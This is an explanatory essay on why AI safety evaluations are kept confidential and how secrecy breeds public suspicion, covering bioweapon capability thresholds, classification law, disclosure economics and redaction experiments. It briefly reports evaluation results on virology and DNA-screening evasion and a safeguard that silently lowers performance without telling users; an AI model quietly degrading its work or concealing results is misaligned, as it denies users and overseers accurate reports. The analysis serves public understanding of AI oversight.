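# Confidential AI safety evaluations and public suspicion

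## What confidential AI safety evaluations keep from the public

A safety evaluation assesses an AI model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour to find out how much harm the model could do. AI companies evaluate their own models before releasing them, and government bodies and independent testers also evaluate some of them. One part, the capability evaluation, measures what a model can do, mostly in dangerous fields. For example, it may test whether the model can find exploitable software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. The findings help the company decide whether to release the model, restrict it to certain users, delay it or withdraw it.

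Companies and governments withhold much about their AI safety evaluations from the public. Some publish long technical reports with passages removed, while others announce that they have run tests but give no results. This secrecy may protect people from dangerous information, but it may also make them suspect that something is being hidden and weaken their trust in the people responsible for AI safety. The strength of each effect depends on what exactly is kept secret.

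### One model from test to release

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's technical report, is more than 200 pages long and covers the tests, the scores and the decision to release the model.

Testing began during the model's training. Engineers saved copies at several points, called snapshots, and one of these was a "helpful-only" copy without safeguards. Testers need such a copy because a model that refuses to answer questions about a virus gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly.

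Anthropic had set its thresholds beforehand in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

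Specialists planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and no specialist in either field gave it 4. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology quiz with images, where human experts average 0.221. Another test asked it to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this test means much, because the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might.

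These numbers alone did not settle the matter. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and treated it as though it did. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. On that basis, it gave everyone access to Fable 5.1, which has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and limited Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this split for the next version, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

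### Eight things that can be secret

A reader with all this information can argue with the company. A virologist might think that 0.87 deserves more weight, or ask why one chemist found the model useless. To argue like this, readers need to know that a test took place, who ran it, the criteria and threshold, the method, the results, the decision, the reasons for it, and any dissent. An institution can withhold any of these while publishing the rest.

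The most basic fact that confidentiality can keep from the public is that a test took place. Legal scholars call a secret shallow if the public knows it exists but not what it contains, and deep if the public doesn't know it exists. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, turned some of its deep secrets into shallow ones. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST. Some were of leading models that were still unreleased, which the announcement did not identify. (CAISI has since changed its name and is now abbreviated CAISSI.) Companies also keep deep secrets. Anthropic did not reveal until August 2026 that it had built a model, called "Model 2" in its risk report, that was more capable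 than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Who ran a test matters because testers differ in skill and in what they stand to gain. NIST disclosed that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's work, but named no agency for any particular test. The threshold matters because a score or the word "passed" is meaningless without it. Anthropic published its 0.80 cut-off. By contrast, President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to use a classified process to measure cyberattack abilities and to set the level that calls for special handling.

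An institution can also publish a result and hold back the method. The Norwegian institute Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's report on that earlier pair of models. Some of those results depended on in-house test software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. The analysis found similar practices at other leading companies. Outsiders can check even less when an institution publishes a verdict without results. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion on CB-2, nobody outside would know that the experts' ratings ran from 0 upwards.

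Users can also see a decision without knowing the reason for it. Fable 5.1 blocks some harmless questions about cybersecurity. Anthropic explained that the model's abilities had grown and that it wanted a wide safety margin while it improved its filters. A user who saw the refusals without that explanation could attribute them to incompetence or something worse. In the earlier models, Simula found a safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to the user, so a person could be subject to a decision without knowing it.

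Dissent is the easiest part of a confidential evaluation to remove without leaving a trace, and the best example comes from outside AI. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which included a dissent attacking its main claims. Dudding's *Spinning Secrets*, a 2021 law journal article, recounts how the Bush administration released an unclassified summary days before Congress was due to vote on war. The summary exaggerated the conclusions and left out every dissent, without the redaction marks that would have shown readers something was missing. The public couldn't read the estimate itself until 2004, well into the war, and even then it was heavily redacted.

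### Why testers withhold information

Testers have four main reasons for secrecy, and each protects something different.

Some information is hazardous in itself. Anthropic can safely report that its model beat the DNA screening test for one pathogen in ten, but publishing the design that beat it could help an attacker start ordering the parts of a virus.

Other information would harm no one if published, but it would ruin the test. Companies train their models partly on text from the public web, so if a virology quiz appeared there with its answers, the next model might learn them in training. Its score would then measure memory instead of skill, a problem researchers call contamination. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but hardly a reason to hide the scores.

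Trade secrets are the third reason. Anthropic redacts its published risk reports to protect, among other things, its training methods and the organisations it works with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers can learn such secrets even from limited access. Some testers see the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which may let them work out its size and internal design. A tester who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. However, a company can show some outsiders material that it withholds from the public. For their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reviewers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February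 2026 risk report.

The last reason is that a test may draw on classified sources. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of an unrepaired flaw in a foreign navy's software, and testers check whether a model can find it. Publishing the task would reveal both the flaw and the agency's knowledge of it. CAISI's agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings.

All four reasons are strongest for withholding methods and detailed results, and much weaker for concealing who ran a test or that a reviewer disagreed. Institutions also have a less respectable motive, avoiding embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues write that one risk of giving outside testers deeper access is damage to a company's reputation if worrying model behaviour becomes public. Readers usually cannot tell which of these motives led to a redaction.

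### Classified documents and unpublished ones

In the United States, "classified" is a legal status with its own rules. Presidents have set most of them by executive order, and the current rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
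- The information falls into one of eight categories. These include intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems, and scientific matters that bear on national security.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The second condition excludes an AI company's own test results from the system unless the company produced them for the government or the government controls them.

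The order sets three levels of classification: "Confidential" for information whose disclosure would cause damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An evaluation can be confidential in the everyday sense without being classified. Officials who have significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. Each classification has an end date, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for information such as the identity of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. If only a small part of a document is sensitive, officials should put that part in a classified annex whenever practicable and leave the rest unclassified. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Nuclear weapons information is covered separately by the Atomic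 Energy Act.

In practice, agencies apply these rules loosely. According to Dudding, federal agencies reported more than 49 million classification decisions in fiscal year 2017. Dudding also cites a former head of the office that oversees the system, who saw routine overclassification, rarely saw anyone challenge it and never saw anyone punished for it. Agencies automatically review most old records for declassification after 25 years, which is too late for a public that wants to judge this year's AI models, though anyone may request an earlier review of a particular document.

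An official can choose not to publish an unclassified document without meeting any of these requirements, such as describing damage or setting an end date. But the public has a stronger claim to see the document. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 presumes that government information is open unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. One exception covers classified material, and a court can independently examine whether an agency has invoked it properly. The agency needs a different exception to withhold an unclassified document. CAISI's May 2026 announcement did not indicate how many of its 40 evaluations were classified and how many were merely unpublished, so an outsider could not know which rules applied.

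### Suspicion and trust

A conspiracy belief is the belief, true or false, that powerful people secretly caused something or are hiding it. Someone who thought in October 2002 that the White House was concealing doubts about Iraq's weapons held a true conspiracy belief. Warranted suspicion is distrust that fits the evidence a person has. A conspiracy belief can be warranted suspicion if it rests on good evidence, but even a true one may be a guess based on no evidence.

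Whether an institution's silence about an evaluation is evidence about the result depends on what the institution usually publishes. Suppose an agency runs 100 evaluations, and 20 of them find something alarming. If it never publishes anything, its silence about one model leaves the chance of an alarming result at 20 per cent. If it instead publishes 64 of the 80 reassuring results and only 2 of the 20 alarming ones, 18 of the 34 unpublished results are alarming, and a citizen who suspects the worst about one of them will be right slightly more than half the time. But the citizen has to know how many tests the agency ran to reason this way, which is why it matters so much whether an institution hides the existence of its tests.

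Disclosure can make people trust an institution more without making it more deserving of trust. The 2002 summary on Iraq looked open but was misleading. Dudding argues that such disclosures are worse than none, because people hold on to false impressions after the full facts emerge. AI companies can also mislead people, though less severely, by how they arrange accurate information. Simula found that Anthropic had quietly reported a serious decline in one model's behaviour beneath a reassuring headline. Anyone who read only the headline would have trusted the model more than the evidence justified.

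A rise in trust is therefore a poor measure of good disclosure. Charnock and colleagues count greater confidence among governments and the public as a benefit of giving outside testers more access. That is true when the testers find careful work, but confidence should fall when they find careless work. Good disclosure helps people tell sound oversight from poor oversight, even if it lowers trust in the institution that discloses. Three METR researchers accepted that risk when they assessed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, that it had redacted nothing, and that they had based the whole review on the company's internal version of the report. Some readers will, with good reason,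 trust the review less because of these disclosures.

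## Theories of how secrecy produces suspicion

Psychologists, economists, legal scholars and philosophers have tried to explain why secrecy makes people suspicious. They wrote about governments, or about sellers who know more than their customers, and hardly any of them had AI in mind. But a confidential AI evaluation puts the public in a similar position, because outsiders have to guess a result that someone else knows.

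### The "something to hide" rule

One explanation comes from lay epistemics, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's theory of how ordinary people form beliefs. The theory holds that people explain what they see by applying if-then rules. Someone who sees wet pavement and believes that rain makes pavements wet concludes that it has rained. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues apply the theory to government documents with blacked-out passages. They propose that many readers hold the rule "if it is redacted, the government has something to hide", so the black bars alone lead them to infer a cover-up. Their experiments on beliefs about a 1996 plane crash gave this some support.

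The rule is literally true, since every redacted document hides something, but the inference that it hides something shameful is doubtful. A person who reads an AI company's risk report and knows about trade secrets may instead apply the rule that companies black out their training methods, and feel no suspicion. Lay epistemics does not specify which rule a reader will use. This makes the theory hard to refute, because whether or not redactions raise suspicion, the result can be explained afterward by assuming that readers used a rule that fits it. Researchers can test the theory properly only if they find out people's rules beforehand or supply one themselves.

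Some people who have seen hidden material think it is reasonable to be suspicious of secrecy. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, published its report in 1997. In the foreword, Moynihan quotes Senator John Kerry on thousands of classified documents about prisoners of war and missing soldiers. Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred pages still needed classification, and that secrecy more often than not served to hide "negative political information". An essay in The New Atlantis reports that History Lab, the historian Matthew Connelly's research group, similarly found that many of the passages agencies had redacted most heavily recorded embarrassing, incompetent or illegal acts.

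Both observations concern old government files. A suspicious reader most needs to know how often officials also withhold documents that contain nothing embarrassing, and neither observation includes that figure.

### The inference in numbers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government evaluation has found a serious flaw in an AI model. The reader also believes that officials withhold 90 per cent of bad results and 30 per cent of good ones. Then the reader learns that officials have withheld this result.

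In a hypothetical set of 1,000 confidential AI safety evaluations, 100 find a serious flaw, and officials withhold 90 of those results. The other 900 find none, and officials withhold 270 of those. Of the 360 withheld results, 90 are bad, so a reader who knows only that a result was withheld should raise the estimated chance of a flaw from 10 to 25 per cent. That much suspicion is warranted, but a reader who jumps to 90 per cent needs other evidence.

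The rise depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Officials who withhold 9 per cent of bad results and 3 per cent of good ones produce the same increase, from 10 to 25 per cent. An agency that publishes nearly everything can therefore cause as much suspicion about the few results it withholds as an agency that withholds far more.

If officials follow a rule fixed before the test, such as classifying every result about cyberattack abilities, they withhold good and bad results equally often. The reader then learns nothing from their silence, and the estimate stays at 10 per cent. Such a rule stops suspicion from growing but does not reduce existing suspicion, so someone who began at 50 per cent stays there.

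The rule works only if officials keep to it when they have good news. Suppose it forbids them to publish any of the 1,000 results, but they reveal 300 of the good ones. The 700 that remain secret include all 100 flaws, so the chance that any one of them hides a flaw rises from 10 to 14 per cent. Officials have reasons to make such exceptions. Presidents have found it convenient to reveal foreign policy successes and new weapons, especially in election years, according to the essay in The New Atlantis. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy's *Overview* describes officials who leak secrets to gain an advantage over rivals or to test the public's reaction to a policy. The commission thought that leaks damage the credibility of the whole system because they make it harder for people to tell which secrets are necessary.

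Few readers do this arithmetic, and the withholding rates are only beliefs, which people base on past scandals, the news or their opinion of whoever is in power.

### When silence amounts to an admission

Economists have studied why an institution would withhold bad results more often than good ones, and how far its audience will infer bad results from silence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models of a seller who knows a product's quality and chooses whether to reveal it.

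To apply their argument to AI companies, suppose each company has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally common, and customers prefer high ones. If customers assumed that a silent company had an average score of 50, every company above 50 would publish. Customers would then lower their guess to 25, the average of the companies still silent, and every company above 25 would publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every company with a score above 0 has published and customers treat silence as proof of the worst possible result.

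Unravelling happens only if publishing has no downside and customers know that a company has a score, can check what it publishes, and are shrewd enough to infer a low score from silence. AI evaluations often fail to meet these conditions. Publishing the evidence for a result may give away hazardous detail. Outsiders often can't check the result, as Simula found with several of Anthropic's strongest claims. If a company with a score of 20 can safely claim 80, an honest company with a real 80 gains little by publishing it, so customers can infer less from its silence.

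In 1985 Ronald Dye changed one of the conditions by assuming that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any information to reveal. A legal ban on publishing has the same effect, as long as outsiders can't tell which companies it covers. Suppose 25 out of 100 AI companies can't publish because the government has classified their tests. The ban is unrelated to their scores, so those scores average 50. The other 75 companies can choose whether to publish.

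In this case, companies that are free to choose stay silent if they score below about 33. Twenty-five companies do so, and their average score is about 17. A customer can't tell whether a silent company chose silence or had no choice, so the best guess at its score is halfway between the two groups' averages of 17 and 50, or about 33. A company that can choose will therefore publish a score of 40, which is above that guess, and withhold a score of 20, which is below it.

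In Dye's model, customers still think less of a silent company, but they no longer assume the worst. The possibility of an innocent explanation protects the 25 companies that have one, though they still look worse than they are, and it also protects 25 that don't. The government could end the second group's protection by publishing a list of the tests it had classified. Customers would then stop drawing conclusions from the silence of companies on the list, and Grossman and Milgrom's model would apply to the rest, which would have to publish or look terrible.

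A vague or confusing reason for secrecy increases suspicion. In 1971 a House subcommittee counted 62 different markings that agencies used to restrict information that was sensitive but not classified. Moynihan's commission still found more than 50 a quarter of a century later, and reported that they confused people both inside and outside the government. Someone who can't tell which rule covers a document can't judge whether the reason for withholding it is innocent.

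### Acknowledged and unacknowledged secrets

All these inferences begin when somebody notices that information is missing, so the public can't make them about a test it doesn't know took place.

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) borrows the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow (acknowledged) and deep (unacknowledged) secrets and applies it to governments. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know a secret exists, how varied they are, how much they know and how early they find out. An AI test known only to a few officials in one office is a deeper secret than one that lawyers and congressional staff also know about.

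A deep secret does no direct damage to trust while it stays deep. Pozen speculates that when it comes out, people may be angrier than they would be about a shallow one, because they had no warning and feel duped. The arithmetic above suggests why the damage could last. Suppose the reader who began at 10 per cent learns from a leak that officials have been concealing whole tests. The reader might decide that such officials rarely withhold good results, and lower the estimate of how often they do from 30 per cent to 10. The next time officials withhold a result, this reader will put the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent instead of 25.

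Moynihan's commission warned that secrecy in one area can increase cynicism and distrust in areas far removed from it. If a wiretapping scandal lowers people's opinion of officials in general, it could also make them more suspicious of AI tests. This is plausible, but the commission's overview gives no survey or experiment to support it.

Deep secrets also tend to come out suddenly. An official who objects to an acknowledged secret programme can argue about it with many people without giving the secret away, but one who objects to a deep secret may have nobody to turn to except the press. Pozen's example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program.

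Governments can make secrets shallower by publishing the rules for keeping them. Americans expect their government to use undercover agents and classify their names, so few people feel deceived when it does. But a published rule prepares people only for the secrets they can imagine. During the Second World War, the public knew the government had military secrets, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was conducting radiation experiments on people. Similarly, if an agency announces that it tests AI models for cyberattack abilities, the public will expect secret scores but not a secret trial on unwitting members of the public.

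Pozen accepts that deep secrecy is sometimes useful. Health officials who discover a new virus may want to say nothing until they know how dangerous it is, because even a vague warning could cause panic. But only the officials who keep the secret can judge whether keeping it is right.

### From suspicion to conspiracy theories

A person can suspect a cover-up without believing in a conspiracy. In *Conspiracy Theories*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) try to explain how people come to believe false conspiracy theories. They argue that most believers have only a few, poor sources of information, and are neither mentally ill nor simply irrational.

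A theory can then spread even among sensible people. Suppose Andrews suggests that a conspiracy caused some deaths. Barnes isn't sure and goes along with him. Charleton has some evidence that they are wrong, but joins them because he assumes that two people wouldn't both believe it without good reason. Anyone who comes later hears three people agree, although only Andrews began with the idea, and he may have been guessing. Secrecy helps such a chain form because nobody in it can look up the facts.

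Sunstein and Vermeule think conspiracy theories are more often justified in closed societies, where there is no free press and people have good reason to disbelieve official denials. In open societies, reporters, courts and rival politicians make it hard to hide serious wrongdoing for long. A classified AI evaluation falls between the two cases, because reporters in an open society can write about it freely but can't repeat the test.

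Sunstein and Vermeule also point to the *New York Times*'s December 2005 report on warrantless wiretapping as a sign that governments can't keep secrets for very long. The programme, which Tamm had revealed, had been running for about four years by then. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time, so the public might learn of a dangerous result long after the decision it should have influenced.

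Officials who hear a false rumour about a secret test have no safe response. If they ignore it, people may think it too silly to answer, or that the officials have no evidence against it. If they deny it, they may draw attention to it and suggest that it deserves an answer. Committed believers will treat the denial as part of the plot. Independent experts are more credible, but only if the government doesn't control them or appear to. Outside reviewers of AI companies face a similar problem. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and a determined sceptic could dismiss the review for that reason, even though Anthropic never used the veto.

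Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that Sunstein and Vermeule use "conspiracy theory" in different senses and end up writing as if every conspiracy theory were objectionable. They acknowledge that some have been true, citing Watergate and the CIA's drug experiments, and limit their proposals to theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. But this doesn't entirely answer Coady, because somebody has to decide which theories are false, and when the evidence is classified, only the people under suspicion can do that. One of the proposals would make matters worse by having government agents join groups of conspiracy theorists, sometimes under false identities, to plant doubts. Sunstein and Vermeule admit that exposure could strengthen the beliefs the agents were trying to weaken.

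### O'Neill's case against transparency as a cure

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) argues that deception is what destroys trust, and doubts that secrecy is the main problem. Families and friends trust one another without disclosing everything, and patients used to trust doctors partly because the doctors kept secrets. Openness may not reduce deception and can encourage it, since people who know that the public will read their words may write something bland or misleading. An AI tester who expects newspapers to publish every internal comment may stop recording doubts.

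O'Neill also thinks that large amounts of information can make it harder to decide whom to trust. People trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. Few people can check a 200-page technical report themselves. She proposes instead that institutions account for their work to independent judges with the time and experience to assess it.

Part of O'Neill's argument is weak. She observes that public distrust grew in the same years as transparency, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Governments may have become more open because people already distrusted them. She also argues that polls are poor evidence of trust, since people who say they distrust hospitals still want operations. If she is right, polls can't show that transparency failed either.

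People's actions can suggest more trust in AI companies than their words do. Someone who tells a pollster that these companies are untrustworthy may ask a chatbot for medical advice the same evening. But O'Neill adds that actions prove little when people have no choice. People can stop using a chatbot, but they can't opt out of the risk that a poorly tested model will help someone make a biological weapon. Their words may be the only evidence of whether they trust AI companies to manage that risk.

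O'Neill's argument is compatible with the economic models. Grossman and Milgrom's result depends on disclosures that customers can check, and O'Neill thinks information people can't check does little for trust. Her defence of some secrecy doesn't extend to deception. An agency can openly refuse to publish a test item without deceiving anyone, but it deceives the public if it publishes a reassuring summary and silently leaves out the dissent, as the Bush administration did with the Iraq estimate in 2002.

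### Predisposition and party loyalty

Secrecy may also have little to do with conspiracy beliefs, and some people may suspect plots whatever officials publish. Nyhan and colleagues measured this predisposition with two statements from earlier research: that a small and secretive group decides much of what happens in the world, and that politics is ultimately a struggle between good and evil. People who agree with these statements are more likely to believe particular conspiracy theories. However, the first statement is almost a conspiracy theory already, so the connection doesn't explain much.

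Party loyalty may also lead people to believe in conspiracies. In *American Conspiracy Theories* (2014), Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent examined more than 100,000 letters to the editor of the *New York Times* from 1890 to 2010. Letters that alleged conspiracies tended to accuse the president's party and its allies, so the targets changed when the other party won the presidency. They found no lasting rise in such letters, although official secrecy expanded enormously after 1940. Newspaper editors choose which letters to print, so the letters are an imperfect record of what the public believed.

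These findings contradict the essay in The New Atlantis, which makes the strongest claim for secrecy as a cause of suspicion. The essay attributes the growth in American conspiracy thinking most directly to the growth of government secrecy since the start of the Cold War, together with the difficulty of keeping secrets in a digital age. Yet it also mentions earlier American fears of Freemasons, anarchists and papal plots, so people plainly didn't need a large classification system to imagine conspiracies.

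Even so, predisposition and secrecy can both matter. Suppose a trusting reader puts the chance of a bad result at 1 per cent and a distrustful one puts it at 50. If the officials who withhold 90 per cent of bad results and 30 per cent of good ones withhold this one, the first reader's estimate should rise to about 3 per cent and the second's to 75. Secrecy raises both estimates, but most of the difference between them comes from where the readers started. Party loyalty can also affect how often people think officials hide good news. A voter who dislikes the president may assume that the administration withholds a result only when it is bad.

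### Predictions that could separate the theories

These theories differ more clearly about what happens when something changes. Researchers can't easily compare them by checking whether secrecy and suspicion occur together, since nearly all of them allow for that.

Suppose an AI company blacks out a passage and cites a rule it adopted before the test. According to the disclosure models, suspicion should return to its starting level among readers who believe the company follows the rule. Under lay epistemics, suspicion should fall only if readers accept the explanation in place of the "something to hide" rule. If predisposition matters most, the explanation should make little difference to people who already distrust the company.

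Predisposition might also determine who reacts to a redaction. Nyhan and colleagues expected black bars to have the largest effect on people prone to conspiracy beliefs, but found no such difference. This is evidence against the idea that only those people react to secrecy, but it helps less in choosing between the other theories. In the arithmetic, readers who start out unsure shift the most, because someone already 99 per cent sure of a cover-up can hardly become more suspicious.

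The disclosure models imply that suspicion will rise when an agency reveals previously unknown tests without their results, because people then know that the results are being withheld and can speculate about why. If Pozen is right, suspicion will still rise less than it would after a leak. A survey in the week of the announcement could make openness look like a mistake, so researchers would need to follow opinion for years and compare it with cases in which the tests were leaked.

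If O'Neill is right, a long report that nobody can check should build less trust than a short one whose main claims an independent expert has checked. Readers who follow the "something to hide" rule should trust the long report more, as long as it has no visible redactions.

A change of president is perhaps the clearest test of whether suspicion comes from secrecy or from party loyalty. If the new administration keeps the same AI tests secret under the same rules, suspicion caused by secrecy should stay about the same, while suspicion caused by party loyalty should fall among the new president's supporters and rise among the old president's.

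## Experiments on redacted and classified documents

Researchers can test some of these predictions by giving randomly chosen groups the same information and varying only how secret it seems. They have tried this with government papers on a plane crash, covert operations abroad and a leak about an environmental bill, among other things. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on secret AI safety evaluations, so these findings can be applied to AI only by analogy.

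### Black boxes on a crash report

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded soon after leaving Kennedy airport in New York, killing all 230 people on board. Federal investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. According to a rival theory, the US Navy hit the plane with a missile by accident and the government is covering it up. Nyhan and colleagues used this theory for their experiments on redaction because it has little to do with party politics and many people have heard of it without having fixed views.

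For their first study, in spring 2014, they recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read a paragraph that presented both explanations of the crash. One group then read three government documents that supported the official explanation: a radio transcript, a summary of the radar evidence and the conclusions of the accident report. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added only over blank space, so both groups could read the same words. A control group read recipes from an old cookbook.

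Participants then rated how likely five statements were, including that a mechanical failure had caused the explosion and that the government was hiding the true cause. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning stronger belief in a conspiracy. They repeated the experiment in August 2015 with 2,515 new participants. The only change was that people who were about to see the redactions first read that the government had made them to protect aviation safety and national security.

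| | Documents without boxes | Documents with boxes | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, average belief | 2.32 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| Study 1, share above the midpoint | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| Study 2, average belief | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.64 |
| Study 2, share above the midpoint | 20% | 24% | 29% |

In both studies, people who saw the black boxes believed in a conspiracy more than people who saw the same words without them. The gap was about 0.2 points in the first study and 0.15 in the second, or 6 and 4 extra believers in every 100 readers. These effects are small but probably real, since the second study reproduced the first with new people. But the same team ran both, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

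Nyhan and colleagues concluded that governments should be more transparent when they release documents to counter conspiracy theories. Full release clearly worked best. But an agency with hazardous details to protect often has to choose between releasing a redacted document and releasing nothing. For that choice, the better comparison is with participants who read a recipe instead of the documents. In the first study, people who read the redacted documents believed in a conspiracy about as much as the recipe readers did, and in the second they believed in it less.

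That is encouraging for an AI company deciding whether to publish a redacted risk report, but the experiment tested a milder form of redaction, because its fake boxes hid no information. Real redactions also remove evidence, and a report without its test scores may have little left to persuade anyone. Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions to have a stronger effect, though they haven't tested this.

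The recipe readers were also in a different position from people who hear about a classified AI test. They knew from the opening paragraph that official documents existed, but nothing suggested that the government was keeping them secret. The experiment had no group that was told the government held documents on the crash and refused to release any of them. Belief in such a group might well have risen above 2.60. The experiment therefore suggests that releasing a redacted report does no more harm than withholding documents without readers noticing. How a redacted report compares with an announced refusal is still unknown.

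### Who reacted, and why

Belief in a conspiracy was linked far more strongly to predisposition than to the black boxes. Among the recipe readers, people with a high predisposition scored 0.67 points higher on the belief scale in the first study and 0.80 points higher in the second, several times the effect of the boxes.

Yet predisposition didn't predict who would react to the boxes. In the first study, the boxes had about twice as much effect on people with a low predisposition as on people with a high one. In the second, people with a high predisposition reacted more. Chance could explain both differences.

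The experiments show less clearly why the boxes mattered. The researchers attribute their effect to the "something to hide" rule from lay epistemics, but readers may also treat an incomplete file as weaker evidence without suspecting anyone. Either explanation would make redacted documents less persuasive than complete ones. In the first study, belief in a cover-up rose by 0.27 points, which fits the researchers' account, but belief that the government had been involved in the explosion rose by almost exactly as much. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because people spent 285 seconds on the redacted documents and 287 on the others.

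An AI company would need to know which explanation is right. A credible reason for the redactions should help if readers suspect the company's motives, but if they find the evidence weak, the company has to supply better evidence, perhaps by letting outsiders read the hidden passages and report on them, as Anthropic did with METR.

### Reasons for secrecy

The security reason in the second study didn't remove the effect of the black boxes. The gap was about 0.05 points smaller than in the first study, so the reason may have reduced the effect, but the two studies aren't enough to tell. Chance alone could easily produce a change of that size, and the studies took place 15 months apart with different people. A proper test would give everyone the same redacted documents and randomly choose which readers also get a reason.

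The second study also does not show whether a rule fixed in advance would stop suspicion from rising. Readers learned why the government had supposedly redacted these documents, but they couldn't know whether it would have redacted them the same way if the evidence had pointed to a missile. The study did not measure whether readers believed the reason.

In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) varied the government's reason for secrecy within one experiment. American adults read about international agreements that the government had negotiated in secret. They generally disliked the secrecy, but found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

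This is better evidence than the Flight 800 studies that the reasons given for secrecy matter, though it concerns a different judgement. Someone can accept that negotiators need privacy and still suspect that they made a bad deal. Hardly any institution would admit to the least popular motive, avoiding embarrassment. An AI company that withholds a test result for that reason will probably cite security or trade secrets instead, which will help only if people believe it.

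### Secrecy and results

People may also forgive secrecy if things turn out well. Americans seem quite hostile to covert action in polls. A 2012 poll about how to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon found more support for direct military action than for covert action. But people may oppose covert operations because they expect them to fail or to involve dirty methods, rather than because of the secrecy itself.

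To separate these objections, Myrick ran three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults (*Why So Secretive?*, 2020). Every participant read two invented stories, one about a repressive dictator and one about a civil war that threatened to spread. In one story the US government told the public about its operation, and in the other it kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval of each operation from 1 to 7, then learned whether it had succeeded and rated it again.

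Before people knew the outcome, secrecy lowered approval by 0.60 points in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. Once they knew it, the effect fell to 0.16 and 0.29. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points. Asking people twice might have exaggerated the outcome's effect, so Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who read the whole story and then answered once. Success still affected approval at least four times as much as secrecy did.

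In the third experiment, participants read that military experts agreed secrecy would not affect the operation's outcome, and that the government had kept the operation secret anyway. The penalty was 0.89 points before the outcome and 0.55 after it. These participants came from a separate sample, but the increase over the first experiment is too large to be due to chance.

Myrick expected people to object more to secrecy when the public opposed the operation. In the second experiment, some participants read that more than 80 per cent of Americans were against interfering. They approved of the operation less than participants who were told nothing about public opinion, but secrecy didn't reduce their approval any more than it did in that group.

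The finding about success is hard to apply to AI. Anyone can see whether a dictator has fallen, but if no one uses a new model to make a weapon, the public can't tell whether the evaluators did good work or the model was never dangerous. People who judge a secret AI test are therefore more like Myrick's participants before they knew the outcome, when secrecy drew more disapproval. The experiment on pointless secrecy applies more directly. An agency has an obvious reason to conceal a dangerous test method, but if it won't even identify the tester, it may seem to be keeping secrets for their own sake.

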